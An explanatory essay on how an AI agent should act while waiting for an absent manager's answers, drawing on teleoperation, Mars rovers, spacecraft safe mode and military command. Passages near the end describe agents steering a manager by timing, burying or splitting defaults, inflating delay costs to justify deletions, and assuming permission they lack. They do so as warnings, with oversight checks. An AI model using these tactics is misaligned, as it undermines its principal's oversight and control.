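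Delay also made small differences in difficulty matter more. Reducing the hole in the plate from 1 inch to 0.625 inches significantly increased the time the students took to position the plate when there was a delay, but made no clear difference when there wasn't. With immediate feedback, the students could jiggle the plate until it fitted, but with the delay they had to wait to see the result of each attempt.

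The arm could not correct itself, which caused two more problems. The students' hands drifted while they waited, and even breathing could spoil a careful alignment, so Black recommended a brake to hold the arm still. The students also could not feel contact, so they sometimes pressed the gripper into the table without realizing it. They could then waste several rounds of moving and waiting before finding out why the arm would not move sideways. A touch sensor at the far end could have detected the contact at once.

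### Supervisory control

In 1967, Ferrell and Sheridan proposed *supervisory control*, in which the remote machine corrects its own movements. The operator sends a goal, such as "pick up the block". The machine closes its fingers until its sensors detect contact, and then lifts. Because it senses and corrects locally, the transmission delay doesn't slow these adjustments. The operator waits only to learn whether the whole step worked.

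In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, Sheridan writes that the operator can also send constraints, plans, assumptions and *contingencies* (instructions for things that might happen). The machine reports what it has accomplished and any difficulties, and sends raw sensor data only on request. People now delegate work to AI agents in a similar way. Sheridan adds that the arrangement helps even without a delay when the machine must react faster than a distant person could, for instance to avoid dropping something.

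*A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* (McCandlish, 1967) compared supervisory control with direct control. People used a pair of simulated fingers on a computer screen to pick up a block and put it in a hole. They could do everything themselves or use three automatic routines: one grasped and lifted the block, one lowered it and searched for the hole, and one set it down and released it. Two people tried both methods, with no delay and with a 12.8-second delay. The table shows their averages with the delay.

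| | Direct control | All three routines |
|---|---|---|
| First operator, time | 210 seconds | 207 seconds |
| First operator, commands | 30.3 | 20.5 |
| Second operator, time | 230 seconds | 286 seconds |
| Second operator, commands | 24.2 | 16.4 |

The routines cut the number of commands by about a third but did not save time. McCandlish found no significant difference in errors. Both operators said the task was much easier with the routines, and the first operator objected when he had to return to direct control.

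The times were disappointing partly because the routines were slow. With no delay, they added 49 seconds to the first operator's average and 38 seconds to the second's. At 12.8 seconds per wait, the first operator had to avoid about four waits to break even, and he seems to have avoided roughly that many. If each wait took hours, avoiding even one would make up for a slow routine.

The operators also kept stopping to check that each routine had worked. McCandlish noted that they wanted to look occasionally at a routine's progress to make sure it was doing what they intended. A separate test suggests that brief updates may be enough. Three people did a similar task with either short moving views or still pictures, shown for 0.6 seconds every 4.2 seconds. One took 176 seconds with the stills and 140 with the moving views, but he had done all the runs with stills first and may have improved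 with practice. The other two showed no significant difference in average time between the two formats.

The main experiment had only two operators, so it is weak evidence about how much supervisory control helps. More recent interviews support the idea that people tolerate longer delays when they give higher-level commands. In *Elicitation of trustworthiness requirements for highly dexterous teleoperation systems with signal latency*, people who operated machines directly accepted delays of up to two seconds. One ocean engineer working with a command team elsewhere had experienced delays of 7 to 15 seconds for low-level commands and 24 hours for high-level objectives.

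Sheridan describes another way to reduce waiting. The operator tries out commands on a simulated machine and sends them only when the result looks right. An agent can similarly run a merging rule on a copy of the customer records before the manager reads her messages, so that she can judge the rule by its results without waiting another round trip.

### One plan a day on Mars

A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, but a rover usually waits much longer for new instructions. NASA's Curiosity, which landed in 2012, normally receives a plan in the Martian morning and works through it during the day. In the afternoon it sends its results to a spacecraft in orbit, which relays them to Earth. During the Martian night, scientists and engineers study the results, agree on what to do next, and write and check the commands. They send the new plan the next Martian morning.

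This allows at most one round trip per Martian day, or *sol*, and often not even that. A sol is about 40 minutes longer than an Earth day, so the results arrive later each day by Earth clocks. The Curiosity team kept Mars time for the first three months, starting work 40 minutes later every day. It has since returned to ordinary working hours, and the results sometimes arrive too late for the day's planning.

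A simplified example shows how often this can happen. Suppose results arrive at 16:00 Mars time and the rover needs its next plan by 10:00. That leaves about 18.5 Earth hours. If planning takes eight hours, the team must start within 10.5 hours of receiving the results. A team that always starts at 08:00 local time can do this on about 44% of sols. If it can start at any time between 06:00 and 11:00, the share rises to about 65%.

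The Curiosity team calls the remaining days *restricted sols*, and often writes one plan for two sols. If the rover drives on the first sol, the team has to write the second sol's instructions before seeing the new surroundings, so it can't safely tell the rover to put its arm on a rock there. The team can instead have the rover study nearby rocks on the first sol and drive on the second. If the rover does drive first, it can spend the next sol on work that needs no chosen target, such as measuring the weather.

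The records agent can likewise leave steps that create new questions until shortly before the manager's next reading.

In *Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations* (2016), Daniel Gaines and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rovers, studied parts of Curiosity's mission and found that progress often depended on how quickly people on Earth could react to what had happened. In *Self-Reliant Rovers for Increased Mission Productivity* (2020), Gaines and colleagues tested a possible remedy on Earth with a research rover, which members of Curiosity's science team used to explore an area in a simulated mission. The rover stayed productive with little contact, although a trial on Earth cannot reproduce everything that goes wrong on Mars.

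### Decisions that moved on board

Driving is the clearest case. Engineers can plan a route in detail only as far as the rover's pictures show the ground clearly. To go farther, the rover has to find hazards and steer around them itself. *Autonomous Robotics Is Driving Perseverance Rover's Progress on Mars* (Vandi Verma and colleagues, 2023) reports that Perseverance, which landed in 2021, drove 17.7 kilometers in its first Martian year, and that its navigation software assessed the ground for 88% of that distance. The rover's longest stretch without human review was 699.9 meters.

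The Curiosity rover can also choose which rocks to study. It vaporizes a tiny spot of rock with a laser to determine what the rock is made of. After a drive, it used to wait for scientists to see the new surroundings and pick a target. Since 2016, software called AEGIS has been able to pick one immediately. Scientists specify in advance what kind of rock they want. The software finds rocks in a picture, ranks them by those criteria and aims the laser at the best match.

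Raymond Francis and colleagues reported in *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (2017) that the software picked the most desired type of material more than 93% of the time over 2.5 kilometers of newly explored ground. No scientist could have chosen a target that soon, so the alternative was blind aiming, which would have hit that material about 24% of the time.

A third decision is when to do each job. Planners allow extra time in case a job runs long, so a rover often finishes early and sits idle until the next scheduled start. Perseverance's onboard planner can rearrange the remaining work as conditions change. Verma and colleagues forecast that it would cut energy use by up to 20% on complex schedules. In 2025, JPL described a simpler change to Curiosity, which can now sleep early when it finishes its work.

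These decisions suit a machine because it can check the relevant facts on the spot and most mistakes do little harm. A laser shot at an uninteresting rock, for example, wastes a few minutes. People on Earth still decide which region to explore and which rocks are worth drilling, because those choices depend on the mission's goals.

### AI-planned drives

In December 2025, JPL used Anthropic's Claude models to plan two of Perseverance's drives. The models analyzed orbital images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulders and sand ripples, and laid out a route as a series of points. Engineers checked the commands in a detailed simulation of the rover before sending them. Perseverance drove 210 meters on December 8 and 246 meters on December 10.

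The models did this work on Earth, so they reduced planning time but didn't eliminate a round trip. Faster planning can still make waiting less common. In the example above, cutting planning from eight hours to four would let a team with a fixed 08:00 start plan from the latest results on 60% of sols instead of 44%.

A change in early 2026 reduced the need for round-trip messages between Mars and Earth. On a long drive, a rover's estimate of its position gradually becomes less certain. Perseverance would sometimes stop short because it could no longer rule out a nearby hazard, and people on Earth then had to work out where it was, which took a day or more. The rover can now find its own position in about two minutes by comparing its pictures with a stored map made from orbit.

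### Conditional instructions

A *conditional instruction* has the form "if you find A, do X; if B, do Y". It lets the principal answer a question before the agent has to ask it. AEGIS works this way, since the rover uses the scientists' criteria to decide what to do with rocks that nobody has seen.

A missing stop condition can cause a long delay. In April 2005, the rover Opportunity was partway through a 90-meter drive when its wheels began to slip in a sand ripple. Engineers had instructed it to turn its wheels far enough to cover the distance, and it was not checking whether it was moving. The wheels kept turning for about another 50 meters' worth of driving and dug themselves in. Engineers needed more than five weeks to free the rover. Afterward, they had it check its progress during drives over risky ground and stop if it was slipping too much.

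The records agent could draft conditional instructions for the manager to approve at one reading:

> - If the name and email address both match, merge the accounts and keep a copy of the originals.
> - If only the email address matches, keep both accounts and add them to a list for me.
> - If you find more than 100 pairs, stop merging and carry on with the other records.
> - If you find a kind of duplicate that these rules don't cover, keep both accounts.

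The third rule serves the same purpose as Opportunity's slip check. A much higher number than expected suggests that something is wrong with the data or the rule. The last rule gives the agent a harmless option in cases the manager did not foresee.

Conditional instructions branch on what the agent finds, whereas the question trees described earlier branch on what the manager answers. A tree requires her to answer again at each level, but she can approve conditional instructions all at once, without knowing which will apply.

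Conditional instructions work only if the agent can tell which condition holds. It can check whether two email addresses match, but if told to "merge them if the customer wouldn't mind", it still has to guess. A long list of rules is also hard to check, and two of them may conflict. It is usually better to write a few rules for the common cases and those where a mistake would do serious harm, and one safe rule for everything else.

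### Tones that show how urgent a contact is

Reading a spacecraft's data takes staff and time on large antennas, even when nothing is wrong. NASA's Deep Space 1, launched in 1998 to test new technology, tried a cheaper method. Onboard software assessed the spacecraft's condition and chose one of four simple radio tones, which a smaller antenna could pick up.

| Signal | Meaning | What the ground should do |
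|---|---|---|
| Green | Everything is normal | Nothing |
| Orange | Something interesting but not urgent has happened | Make contact when convenient |
| Yellow | Data or equipment may be lost if contact comes too late | Make contact within a set time |
| Red | An emergency that the spacecraft cannot fix | Make contact immediately |
| No tone | The beacon is off, the antenna points the wrong way, or a fault prevents transmission | Investigate |

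New Horizons later used a similar method on its way to Pluto, sending a tone once a week during the long periods when most of its systems were off.

An agent that states in its message header whether it needs a decision can also state how soon it needs one. If the records manager read "Decision needed by 03:00, when I run out of other work" at 17:00, she would know that the question cannot wait until 09:00. Without the deadline, she would have no way to know when the agent's independent work will end.

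Regular signals also make silence informative. If the agent reports before every reading and one report is missing, the manager has reason to check on it. She can't tell smooth progress from a crash if the agent writes only when it has a question. But the signal depends on the agent's assessment of its own work, so an agent that has confidently merged the wrong accounts will still report that all is well.

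### Stopping safely

When a spacecraft detects a fault it can't handle, it usually enters *safe mode*. It abandons its current plan, switches off equipment it doesn't need, turns its solar panels toward the Sun if it has any, and waits for instructions from Earth. Engineers design safe mode so that the spacecraft can survive in it for a long time.

New Horizons entered safe mode on July 4, 2015, ten days before it was due to pass Pluto. While it was preparing for the encounter, a timing flaw in its commands had overloaded its main computer. It switched to its backup computer and began signaling Earth. Each exchange took about nine hours, and the spacecraft resumed science work on July 7. The team lost some observations but none of the most important ones.

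During the encounter, stopping would have been far worse, because New Horizons could not turn back and would have missed Pluto. For those days, the team set it to fix what it could and rejoin its schedule instead of waiting for help. Landing on Mars is even more extreme, because a spacecraft falling through the atmosphere cannot safely pause.

Stopping is therefore a good response to trouble only if the situation will not get worse before someone answers. If the records agent is halfway through a merge, with invoices attached to one account and loyalty points to another, it should first finish or undo that merge. Whether it should then wait for an answer or continue without one depends on how much harm delay or an error would do, which a later section covers.

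### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

The way waiting time adds up is the lesson from teleoperation that applies most directly to agents. Whether a person is moving a mechanical hand or answering questions about customer accounts, the total wait grows with the number of contacts and the delay at each one. Settling more decisions per contact reduces the wait, as does leaving the rest to whoever can check the facts on the spot.

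A rover has limited power and can't be in two places at once, so waiting often wastes its day. But an AI agent that works on copies of files can prepare a version for each likely answer while it waits, then use the one that matches the reply.

In other respects, the space teams have it easier, because they know when the next contact will be and almost always get it. Even when the Sun comes between Earth and Mars, roughly every 26 months, they know the dates well ahead and send about two weeks of instructions beforehand. The records manager might miss a reading without warning, so her agent also needs a plan for when no answer comes.

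Spacecraft also have attentive principals. Many people wait for a rover's results and study them as part of their job. They will notice an odd reading even if the rover does not flag it. A manager who gives an agent two minutes at 17:00 probably won't, so the agent has to point out anything unusual.

Finally, scientists on Earth settle their disagreements, such as whether to drill or drive, before they send a rover its plan. A company may not have settled its disagreements before it instructs an agent. If the sales department wants to keep inactive accounts and the legal department wants them removed, the agent can't work out which to follow by gathering more information. It needs to raise the conflict while the people who can settle it are still available.

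## Stating a default action: lessons from military command

A default action keeps the work moving when no reply comes, but the agent may then act on a decision its principal never considered.

Armed forces have two main ways of handling this problem. In *mission command*, the superior explains the purpose, limits and acceptable risk beforehand, and the subordinate acts within them when out of contact. In *command by negation*, also known as *command by veto*, the subordinate reports an intended action and carries it out unless the superior forbids it.

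### Mission command

Mission command comes from the 19th-century Prussian army, whose leaders gave up some control so that officers could act quickly in confused battles. It requires the superior to trust the subordinate's judgment, and the subordinate to trust that the superior will support a reasonable decision even if it turns out badly.

The superior's main tool is the *commander's intent*, a short statement of the purpose and the result they want. Subordinates rely on it when the plan no longer fits. The U.S. Navy's *Naval Command and Control* (1995) treats intent as a way to exercise control in advance. Its model is Admiral Nelson, who explained his ideas thoroughly to his captains before a battle, then left them almost complete freedom. At Trafalgar in 1805, he maneuvered the British fleet with only three general tactical signals. The manual recommends closer control for some work,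 such as procedures that people must follow exactly for safety.

Officers often fill their statements of intent with instructions about method. Before a training exercise, one American brigade commander wrote a long statement that told each unit where to go and what to attack. When a battalion commander later asked him to clarify the battalion's mission, he replied that if the battalion got its task wrong, another unit could not get through. That answer was more useful than the written statement because it gave the battalion commander a purpose he could still pursue if the plan failed.

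In *Put the Commander back in Commander's Intent*, Shafley describes a similar experience as a U.S. Navy captain. His staff produced carefully formatted orders, but he still had to summarize them in plain language for the commanders under him. He admires a letter Admiral Nimitz sent before the Battle of Midway in 1942, which told two admirals in five sentences when to risk their ships. Shafley sums up the letter as telling them to avoid attack unless they knew they could win.

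The manager of the customer-records project could write something equally short:

> Move the records so that staff can serve every customer from the new system. The records can be untidy, but none may be lost or mixed up, even if that means finishing late.

This doesn't mention duplicates, but it tells the agent to leave doubtful pairs separate.

### When initiative helps and when it does not

During the First World War, Henry Stoker commanded the Australian submarine AE2. His orders were to get through the Dardanelles, a strait in Turkey, sink any minelayers he saw, and then "run amok" in the Sea of Marmara to disrupt Turkish shipping to and from Gallipoli. He had little intelligence and no modern means of communication, so he had to scout for himself and decide which risks to take with his crew. *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto*, an Australian account of naval command, judges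 that he achieved what his superiors intended.

The same freedom caused problems in Israel's Sinai Campaign of 1956. Moshe Dayan, who led the Israeli forces, described giving a unit commander a target, a direction of advance and 48 hours to reach the Suez Canal. The commander was to report progress but not to ask for more men or vehicles. Dayan's brigade commanders did not coordinate with one another, and once a whole brigade watched while two others fought for an objective. Dayan later recognized that he had given up too much control.

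Stoker operated largely alone, while each Israeli brigade's choices affected the others. An agent is in the brigades' position if other people or agents use the same data. Suppose a second agent is moving the company's invoices and identifies customers by their old account numbers. The records agent could follow its manager's intent perfectly and still break the invoice agent's work by changing those numbers. The manager should therefore name the decisions that the two agents must agree on.

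### Naming in advance what the superior must hear

Commanders who delegate decisions still need some information quickly so they can make decisions in time. They list it in advance as *critical information requirements*. Guidance from the Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguishes these from "wake-up criteria", which often concern smaller tactical matters and can distract a commander from larger decisions. The guidance also recommends giving context with each report and revising the list as the situation changes.

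A list that is too long defeats its purpose. Shafley recalls becoming tired from endless phone calls in the middle of the night. His own orders had asked for the information the callers gave him, but it turned out to be irrelevant.

The records manager could give her agent two short lists:

- **Tell me at my next reading** if you find more than 100 duplicate pairs, if some customers seem to have two accounts on purpose, or if you expect to finish after 09:00.
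- **Phone me at once** if records are disappearing from the old system or if one customer can see another's data.

After each call, the agent can ask whether she would want to hear about the same thing again.

### How well subordinates predict an absent superior

Mission command works only if subordinates can tell what their superior would want. Lawrence Shattuck, a U.S. Army officer who taught at West Point, studied this in four active-duty battalions and described the results in 2000.

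Each battalion commander received an order to defend an area and be ready to counterattack. The commanders and their staffs had a week to write their own orders, including a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write orders for their companies and explain them to the battalion commander. They believed the exercise was only practice in writing orders.

The company commanders then received two reports of unexpected events. In one, the company could not complete its mission but could still help achieve the battalion's larger goal. In the other, the company had succeeded easily and its commander had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders' statements of intent contained enough information to guide a response in both cases. The battalion commanders had said what they expected each company commander to do, and afterward judged whether the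 answers matched.

| Result | Answers out of 32 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The battalion commander judged the answer a match | 17 | 53% |
| Matched only by luck, because the company commander had misread the situation | 3 | 9% |
| Judged a match, but substantially different from the expected action | 3 | 9% |
| Real matches | 11 | 34% |

The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for one week to 21 months, but those who had served longer did not clearly do better.

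Those who matched their commander's intent first worked out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the written intent and recognized that they had to coordinate with neighboring units. Those who did not match it generally ignored the statement of intent. Some stuck to their original task even though events elsewhere had put the larger goal at risk, and a few refused to act without more information.

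The sample was only 16 company commanders. The situations were deliberately unusual, so the match rate for routine decisions may be much higher. The study measured whether decisions matched what the battalion commander expected, not whether they would have worked, so a mismatch was not necessarily a bad decision. Even so, these trained officers had spent a week on the plan and discussed it with their superior. An agent with a paragraph of instructions should be cautious about *g*, the probability that its guess is right, when something happens that the instructions did not cover.

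One remedy is for the agent to reread the instructions before choosing a default and cite the passage it relies on. Another is to agree on what words mean. In some of the cases Shattuck studied, the two levels of command disagreed about military terms. An officer who understands "delay" differently from his superior may make the wrong decision. Virgadamo (2019), in *Doctrinal Shortfalls in Navy Mission Command*, complains that U.S. Navy manuals use words such as "destroy", "neutralize" and "seize" without defining how they differ. In the records project, "inactive" could mean no orders for one year or for three.

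Shattuck also proposed a training exercise in which the commander and the subordinates separately watch three to five invented surprises disrupt the plan, explain on video what should happen, and then compare their reasoning. An agent can do a quick version when it receives a job. It writes down how it thinks the manager would handle three awkward cases, then asks her about them. If its prediction about customers who share an email address is wrong, for example, she can correct its understanding before she leaves.

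### Command by negation

Navies developed command by negation between the Second World War and the 1950s. Radar gave captains more information than they could absorb on the bridge, and aircraft and guided weapons left them less time to decide. Captains began to let trained officers carry out planned responses, mostly defensive or procedural, and stepped in only to change or stop a decision. A subordinate at a distance can do something similar by reporting what they intend to do "unless otherwise directed".

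*Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto* defines command by veto as delegation "within defined limits, exercised in the presence of the officer who made the delegation". The captain may be present in the room or on a communication circuit. The limits can change with the threat level and with whether the captain is in the operations room. The captain never delegates some decisions, such as launching long-range strike missiles.

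Reporting an action in advance is useful only if the superior can still prevent it. The report has to arrive, the superior has to read it and notice the mistake, and the order to stop has to get back in time. If *s* is the probability that all of this happens when the default is wrong, then

**chance that a wrong default goes ahead = (1 − g) × (1 − s)**

Mission command reduces this risk by raising *g*, because a subordinate who understands the purpose guesses better. A veto reduces it by raising *s*.

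Suppose the records agent sends a default at 10:00 that is 80% likely to be right. The manager misses one 17:00 reading in five but always catches up at 09:00. When she reads a wrong default, she notices and stops it nine times out of ten.

| Deadline | Chance that she reads it in time | *s* | Chance that a wrong default goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16:00 the same day | 0% | 0 | 20% |
| 17:30 the same day | 80% | 0.72 | 5.6% |
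| 09:30 the next day | 100% | 0.90 | 2% |

With the 16:00 deadline, the offer of a veto has no effect, although the message looks as considerate as the others. If the manager instead gave the agent a clear statement of intent that raised *g* to 0.95, the risk would be 5% without any veto. Combining that statement with a 17:30 deadline would lower the risk to 1.4%.

### The dispute over command by negation

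American officers disagree about whether command by negation is a form of mission command. General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued in 2012 that the services were using different phrases for the same idea. Tim McGeehan's *Unmanned Mission Command* takes a similar view and argues for extending the practice to autonomous machines. It argues that naval officers are well prepared for this because they have let subordinates work this way for decades.

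Schaub (2017), in *Mission Command and the United States Navy*, reports Dempsey's view but rejects it. He argues that command by negation depends on constant communication over networks an enemy could disrupt. He also argues that it leaves the final say with someone removed from the problem, and that it signals distrust, so subordinates don't develop the habit of deciding. A destroyer squadron's post on the U.S. Naval Institute blog also urges officers to move beyond command by negation and rely on carefully written intent.

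Schaub overstates his case when he describes command by negation as requiring approval for every action, since it is meant to let the subordinate proceed without waiting for approval. Virgadamo objects more convincingly that the superior must be able both to see what the subordinate is doing and to send the order to stop. He accepts that the system could in theory work without communications if the superior's intent were clear, but thinks the Navy has come to rely on its networks in practice.

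Virgadamo also describes an experiment by Mats Persson and Georgios Rigas in which people put out simulated fires. Command by negation worked significantly better overall than direct orders or a control condition, but all three did equally badly when the commander had many units and little time. The overall result supports letting subordinates act without waiting for orders. It does not show that a veto works when the superior is away, because the experiment did not compare command by negation with mission command when communications were lost.

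The result for overloaded commanders should worry anyone who runs many agents. A manager who receives 30 messages a day that begin "unless you object" can't examine each one closely, so *s* falls even if she reads them all. An agent should save such messages for decisions where her objection would matter and decide the rest itself, based on her stated intent.

### How to write a default

A default needs six parts:

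1. **The action.** The agent states exactly what it will do. "I will use my judgment" gives the manager nothing to object to.
2. **The deadline.** This is a clock time after at least one of her readings, with enough time for her to think and reply.
3. **The reason.** The agent names the instruction or record it relies on. The manager may know that the record is out of date even if the action looks sensible.
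4. **How to stop it.** A one-word reply should be enough, and the agent should check for one just before it acts.
5. **How to undo it.** The agent states what a reversal would involve and whether it will become harder with time.
6. **What is excluded.** The agent lists related actions that it will not take without an answer.

If the facts change before the deadline, the default lapses. A manager who did not object to a plan for 40 pairs of accounts has not considered the same plan for 400, so the agent needs to write again. Once a default takes effect, the agent should mention it in its next report so that a manager who missed the original message can still reverse it.

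### Defaults for the three open points

| | Date format | Duplicate accounts | Inactive accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Use day-month-year in the reports | Keep all accounts separate, and try out the 31 likely merges on a copy | Leave them alone |
| Deadline | 18:00 today | 18:00 today for the trial on the copy | None |
| Reason | All the old reports use this format | A missed merge is easier to fix than a wrong one | Deletion is permanent |
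| How to stop it | Reply with another format | Reply "no trial", or choose a merging rule | Nothing to stop |
| How to undo it | Change a setting and rerun the reports | Discard the copy | Nothing to undo |
| Excluded | Sending reports outside the company | Merging accounts in the live system | Deleting any account, however long the silence |

The message about dates can be short and still include all six parts:

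> **Date format (question D1).** All the old reports use day-month-year, so I will use it from 18:00 today unless you reply with another format. If you change your mind later, I can rerun the reports in ten minutes. I won't send any outside the company until you approve the format.

For duplicates, the agent recommended merging the 31 matching pairs, but its default was to keep all accounts separate. A recommendation is what the agent thinks the manager should choose, while a default has to be acceptable even if she never reads the message. If her original instructions had told the agent to clean up duplicates, it would already have had permission to merge, and it could have made merging the 31 pairs its default while keeping the original records.

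The only acceptable default for inactive accounts is to leave them alone. Even that can cause problems, for instance if the law requires the company to erase some customers' data by a certain date. The agent should then use the manager's emergency channel or contact someone else with authority over the data, but it still should not treat the lack of a reply as permission to delete anything. It should decide separately whether to continue with the rest of the job in the meantime.

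### When silence can count as consent

In command by veto, a subordinate states a plan and can assume it is approved unless the commander objects. This is reasonable because the commander is present and has already delegated that kind of decision. An agent whose principal is away should treat silence as consent only if the principal saw the message, the agent already had authority for the action, and the deadline left fair time to object.

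#### Whether the principal saw the message

Silence is evidence of agreement only to the extent that the principal would have objected to a mistake. Suppose again that the agent is 80% likely to be right and that the manager would stop a wrong default nine times out of ten if she read it. The table shows how likely the default is to be right if the deadline passes without a reply.

| What the agent knows | Chance that the default is right |
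|---|---|
| She has read the message, and she replies only to object | 98% |
| She had an 80% chance of reading it, and she replies only to object | 93% |
| She has not read it | 80% |
| She always replies to messages she has read | 80% |

In the last row, silence means only that she has not read the message. An agent should therefore learn its principal's habits before it interprets silence. A read receipt helps, but it may show only that she opened the message on her phone between meetings.

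#### Whether the authority already existed

Even strong evidence that the manager agrees is not permission. An employee may be almost certain that the company would approve a payment and still have no right to make it. An agent can treat silence as approval of how it plans to use authority it already has, but not as a grant of new authority. The manager's request to move the records authorizes the agent to choose how dates appear in reports, but not to delete customers.

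Agents can wrongly assume they have permission even when a principal's silence isn't involved. In October 2026, ABC News reported that OpenAI had found its agents treating routine instructions as permission they did not have.

Deletion fails this test, and its expected loss is also too high. Even in the table's best case, the default has a 2.4% chance of being wrong. With $10,000 at stake, as before, the expected loss is $244, about 20 times the cost of asking.

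It is best to settle an agent's authority before the principal leaves. A Marine Corps Association article (2025) criticizes the Marines' own system of delegation for being too slow and relying on communications. A principal can avoid this problem by listing at the start what the agent may do without asking, what it may do if she does not object, and what always needs her explicit approval.

#### Whether the deadline was fair

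Whether a deadline is fair depends on the principal's opportunities to respond rather than the number of hours. If an agent sends a question at 17:05 with a deadline of 08:30, the manager has no chance to read it, even though the deadline is more than 15 hours away. A question sent at 16:55 with a deadline of 17:30 gives her 35 minutes, which may be fair if it concerns a date format but would be unfair if she had to consult the legal department first.

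The agent should record "approved" and "no objection received" separately. If the manager never replied but the agent writes "the manager approved day-month-year", another agent may later treat that date format as a firm company rule. The agent should also not treat one silence as permission for the next case, because the manager may have overlooked the first message.

### Defaults that favor the agent's own plan

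Whoever writes the default has an advantage, because it takes effect unless someone steps in to change it. The survey experiments on listed answers suggest that people often accept the choices they are given, and a busy manager may accept a default in the same way. An agent could therefore get the fastest option accepted by making it the default, without saying anything false.

An agent could make its preferred plan the default even when another option would be easier to reverse. It could send the question just after the manager reads messages and set the deadline just before the manager reads them again. It could mention the default late in a long progress report, or divide a large change into small ones that each seem too minor to question. If the agent merges ten pairs of accounts a night by default, it will have merged 300 pairs in a month without the manager ever considering a merging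 policy.

An agent may do these things without intending to manipulate anyone. If it has learned that questions sent at 17:05 rarely lead to objections, it may come to prefer that time. To check for this, the agent can imagine that it preferred the other option and ask whether it would still choose the same default, deadline and place in the message. If not, it should change them.

The manager should not have to rely on the agent's own check. She can set rules at the start, for example that no default takes effect until she has read her messages and had a chance to object, and that related changes count as one decision. She can also use a separate program to record when each message was sent, when she opened it and when the agent acted. If many defaults took effect before she opened the messages about them, she should shorten the list of things the agent may do without a reply.

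## Proceeding, waiting or stopping while a question is open

A default settles what the agent will do at its deadline, but the agent still has to use the hours before then. Some questions also have no acceptable default except leaving things alone, such as whether to delete the inactive accounts. While a question is open, the agent has five choices, and it should usually consider them in this order:

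1. **Do independent work.** The manager's answer can't spoil it.
2. **Prepare a version for each likely answer.**
3. **Act on a single guess, in a way it can undo.**
4. **Wait.** The agent leaves the affected work as it is and stays ready to resume.
5. **Stop safely.** The agent finishes or undoes any half-done step, saves its work, shuts down the machines it is using and leaves a note on how to resume.

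An extra version is worth building if the chance that the manager will choose it, multiplied by the hourly cost of redoing work (*r*), exceeds the hourly cost of building it. If redoing work costs $15 an hour and running a second copy of the agent costs $2 an hour, the chance that the manager will choose the extra version must be more than about 13%.

Whether to wait or stop depends partly on what it costs to stay ready. Suppose the agent's rented servers cost $4 an hour, and shutting them down and restarting them costs $20. Stopping is cheaper if the wait will last more than five hours. If damage is spreading and the agent doesn't know why, for example if records are disappearing, it should stop at once.

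### When acting is cheaper than waiting

The hardest choice comes when the agent has no work left that doesn't depend on the answer. Suppose the records agent has only the customers' logins left to set up. It is 80% sure that customers should keep their old login names rather than use their email addresses. The new system will email all customers their login names when it starts.

The manager has authorized routine emails about the move, but nobody can unsend them. A wrong email would cost the company about $140 in staff time and small credits to confused customers. Each hour of delay costs $10, and each hour of work the agent has to redo costs $15.

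Let *D* be the time left until the reply, counted from the moment the agent runs out of other work. The expected costs are:

**waiting: wD**

**acting: (1 − g)(rD + H)**

With these figures, waiting costs 10*D* and acting costs 0.2 × (15*D* + 140), or 3*D* + 28. The two costs are equal when *D* is four hours. If the agent runs out of other work at 14:00, the manager will read its question in three hours. Waiting costs $30 and acting costs $37, so the agent should wait. If it runs out at 18:00, the manager won't read the question for 15 hours. Waiting then costs $150 and acting costs $73.

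In general, the break-even delay is

**D = (1 − g)H / (w − (1 − g)r)**

| Probability that the guess is right | Acting is cheaper if the reply is further away than |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 45 minutes |
| 0.8 | 4 hours |
| 0.5 | 28 hours |
| 0.4 | 84 hours |
| One third or less | Never |

In the last row, the expected loss from redoing work is at least as large as the loss from delay, so acting is never the better choice, however long the wait.

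If *H* is zero, the costs of acting and waiting are both proportional to *D*, so the agent should act whenever (1 − *g*)*r* is less than *w*, however long the reply takes. It therefore helps to separate the permanent part of a step from the rest. If the agent can set up the logins but hold back the email, acting has an expected cost of only $3 an hour, and it can start immediately. With a three-hour wait, this lowers the expected cost from $37 to $9. Raising *g* from 0.8 to 0.95 would lower it by about as much.

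The hourly cost *r* includes the cost of any delay from redoing the work. In this example, $10 of the $15 could be for delay and $5 for computing and cleaning up. If a mistake wastes only time, *r* equals *w*, and acting reversibly on even a poor guess is no worse than waiting, because the agent would otherwise have spent those hours idle.

### Losses the agent may not risk

For the inactive accounts, with a guess that is 95% likely to be right and $10,000 at stake, the same formula gives a break-even delay of 54 hours. Alarmingly, an agent following the formula would delete the accounts if the manager went on holiday for a week.

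The agent still isn't allowed to delete them, because the manager never authorized that risk. The formula applies only to losses that the principal has authorized the agent to risk. For any other loss, the agent has to wait, stop or find someone with the authority to decide, however much harm the delay causes.

The principal should also set *w*, or at least check it. If the agent overestimates the cost of delay at $100 an hour, the break-even delay for deletion falls from 54 hours to 5. An agent biased toward finishing its task could justify almost any action this way, even if it judged the action's danger correctly.

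### When the agent does not know how long the reply will take

The calculation so far requires an expected value for *D*, which can change as the silence continues. Suppose the manager no longer keeps fixed hours. Nine times out of ten, she is at her desk and replies after ten minutes on average. Otherwise she is away and takes ten hours on average. In either case, if she hasn't replied yet, the chance that she replies in the next minute is the same however long the agent has waited.

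| Silence so far | Chance that she is away | Expected further wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1.2 hours |
| 30 minutes | 68% | 6.9 hours |
| 1 hour | 98% | 9.8 hours |

The wait gets longer because silence is evidence that she is away. Someone at her desk would probably have replied within half an hour. This could also explain why, in the programmers' logs described earlier, a gap of more than 20 minutes usually lasted hours.

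The agent can use this to decide when to stop waiting. In the login example, each hour of waiting costs $10. Acting adds an expected $28 for the email, but each hour from then until the reply costs only $3 in expected rework. Waiting six more minutes therefore costs an extra 70 cents. A reply in that time would save the $28, so the wait is worthwhile only if the chance of one is above 2.5%. With this manager, the chance drops below that level after about an hour.

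| What the agent does | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Acts at once | $31.45 |
| Waits for the reply, however long it takes | $11.50 |
| Waits one hour, then acts | $7.76 |
| Waits four hours, then acts | $8.69 |

If the manager reads messages only at fixed times, silence before the next reading tells the agent nothing.

### A rule that needs no forecast

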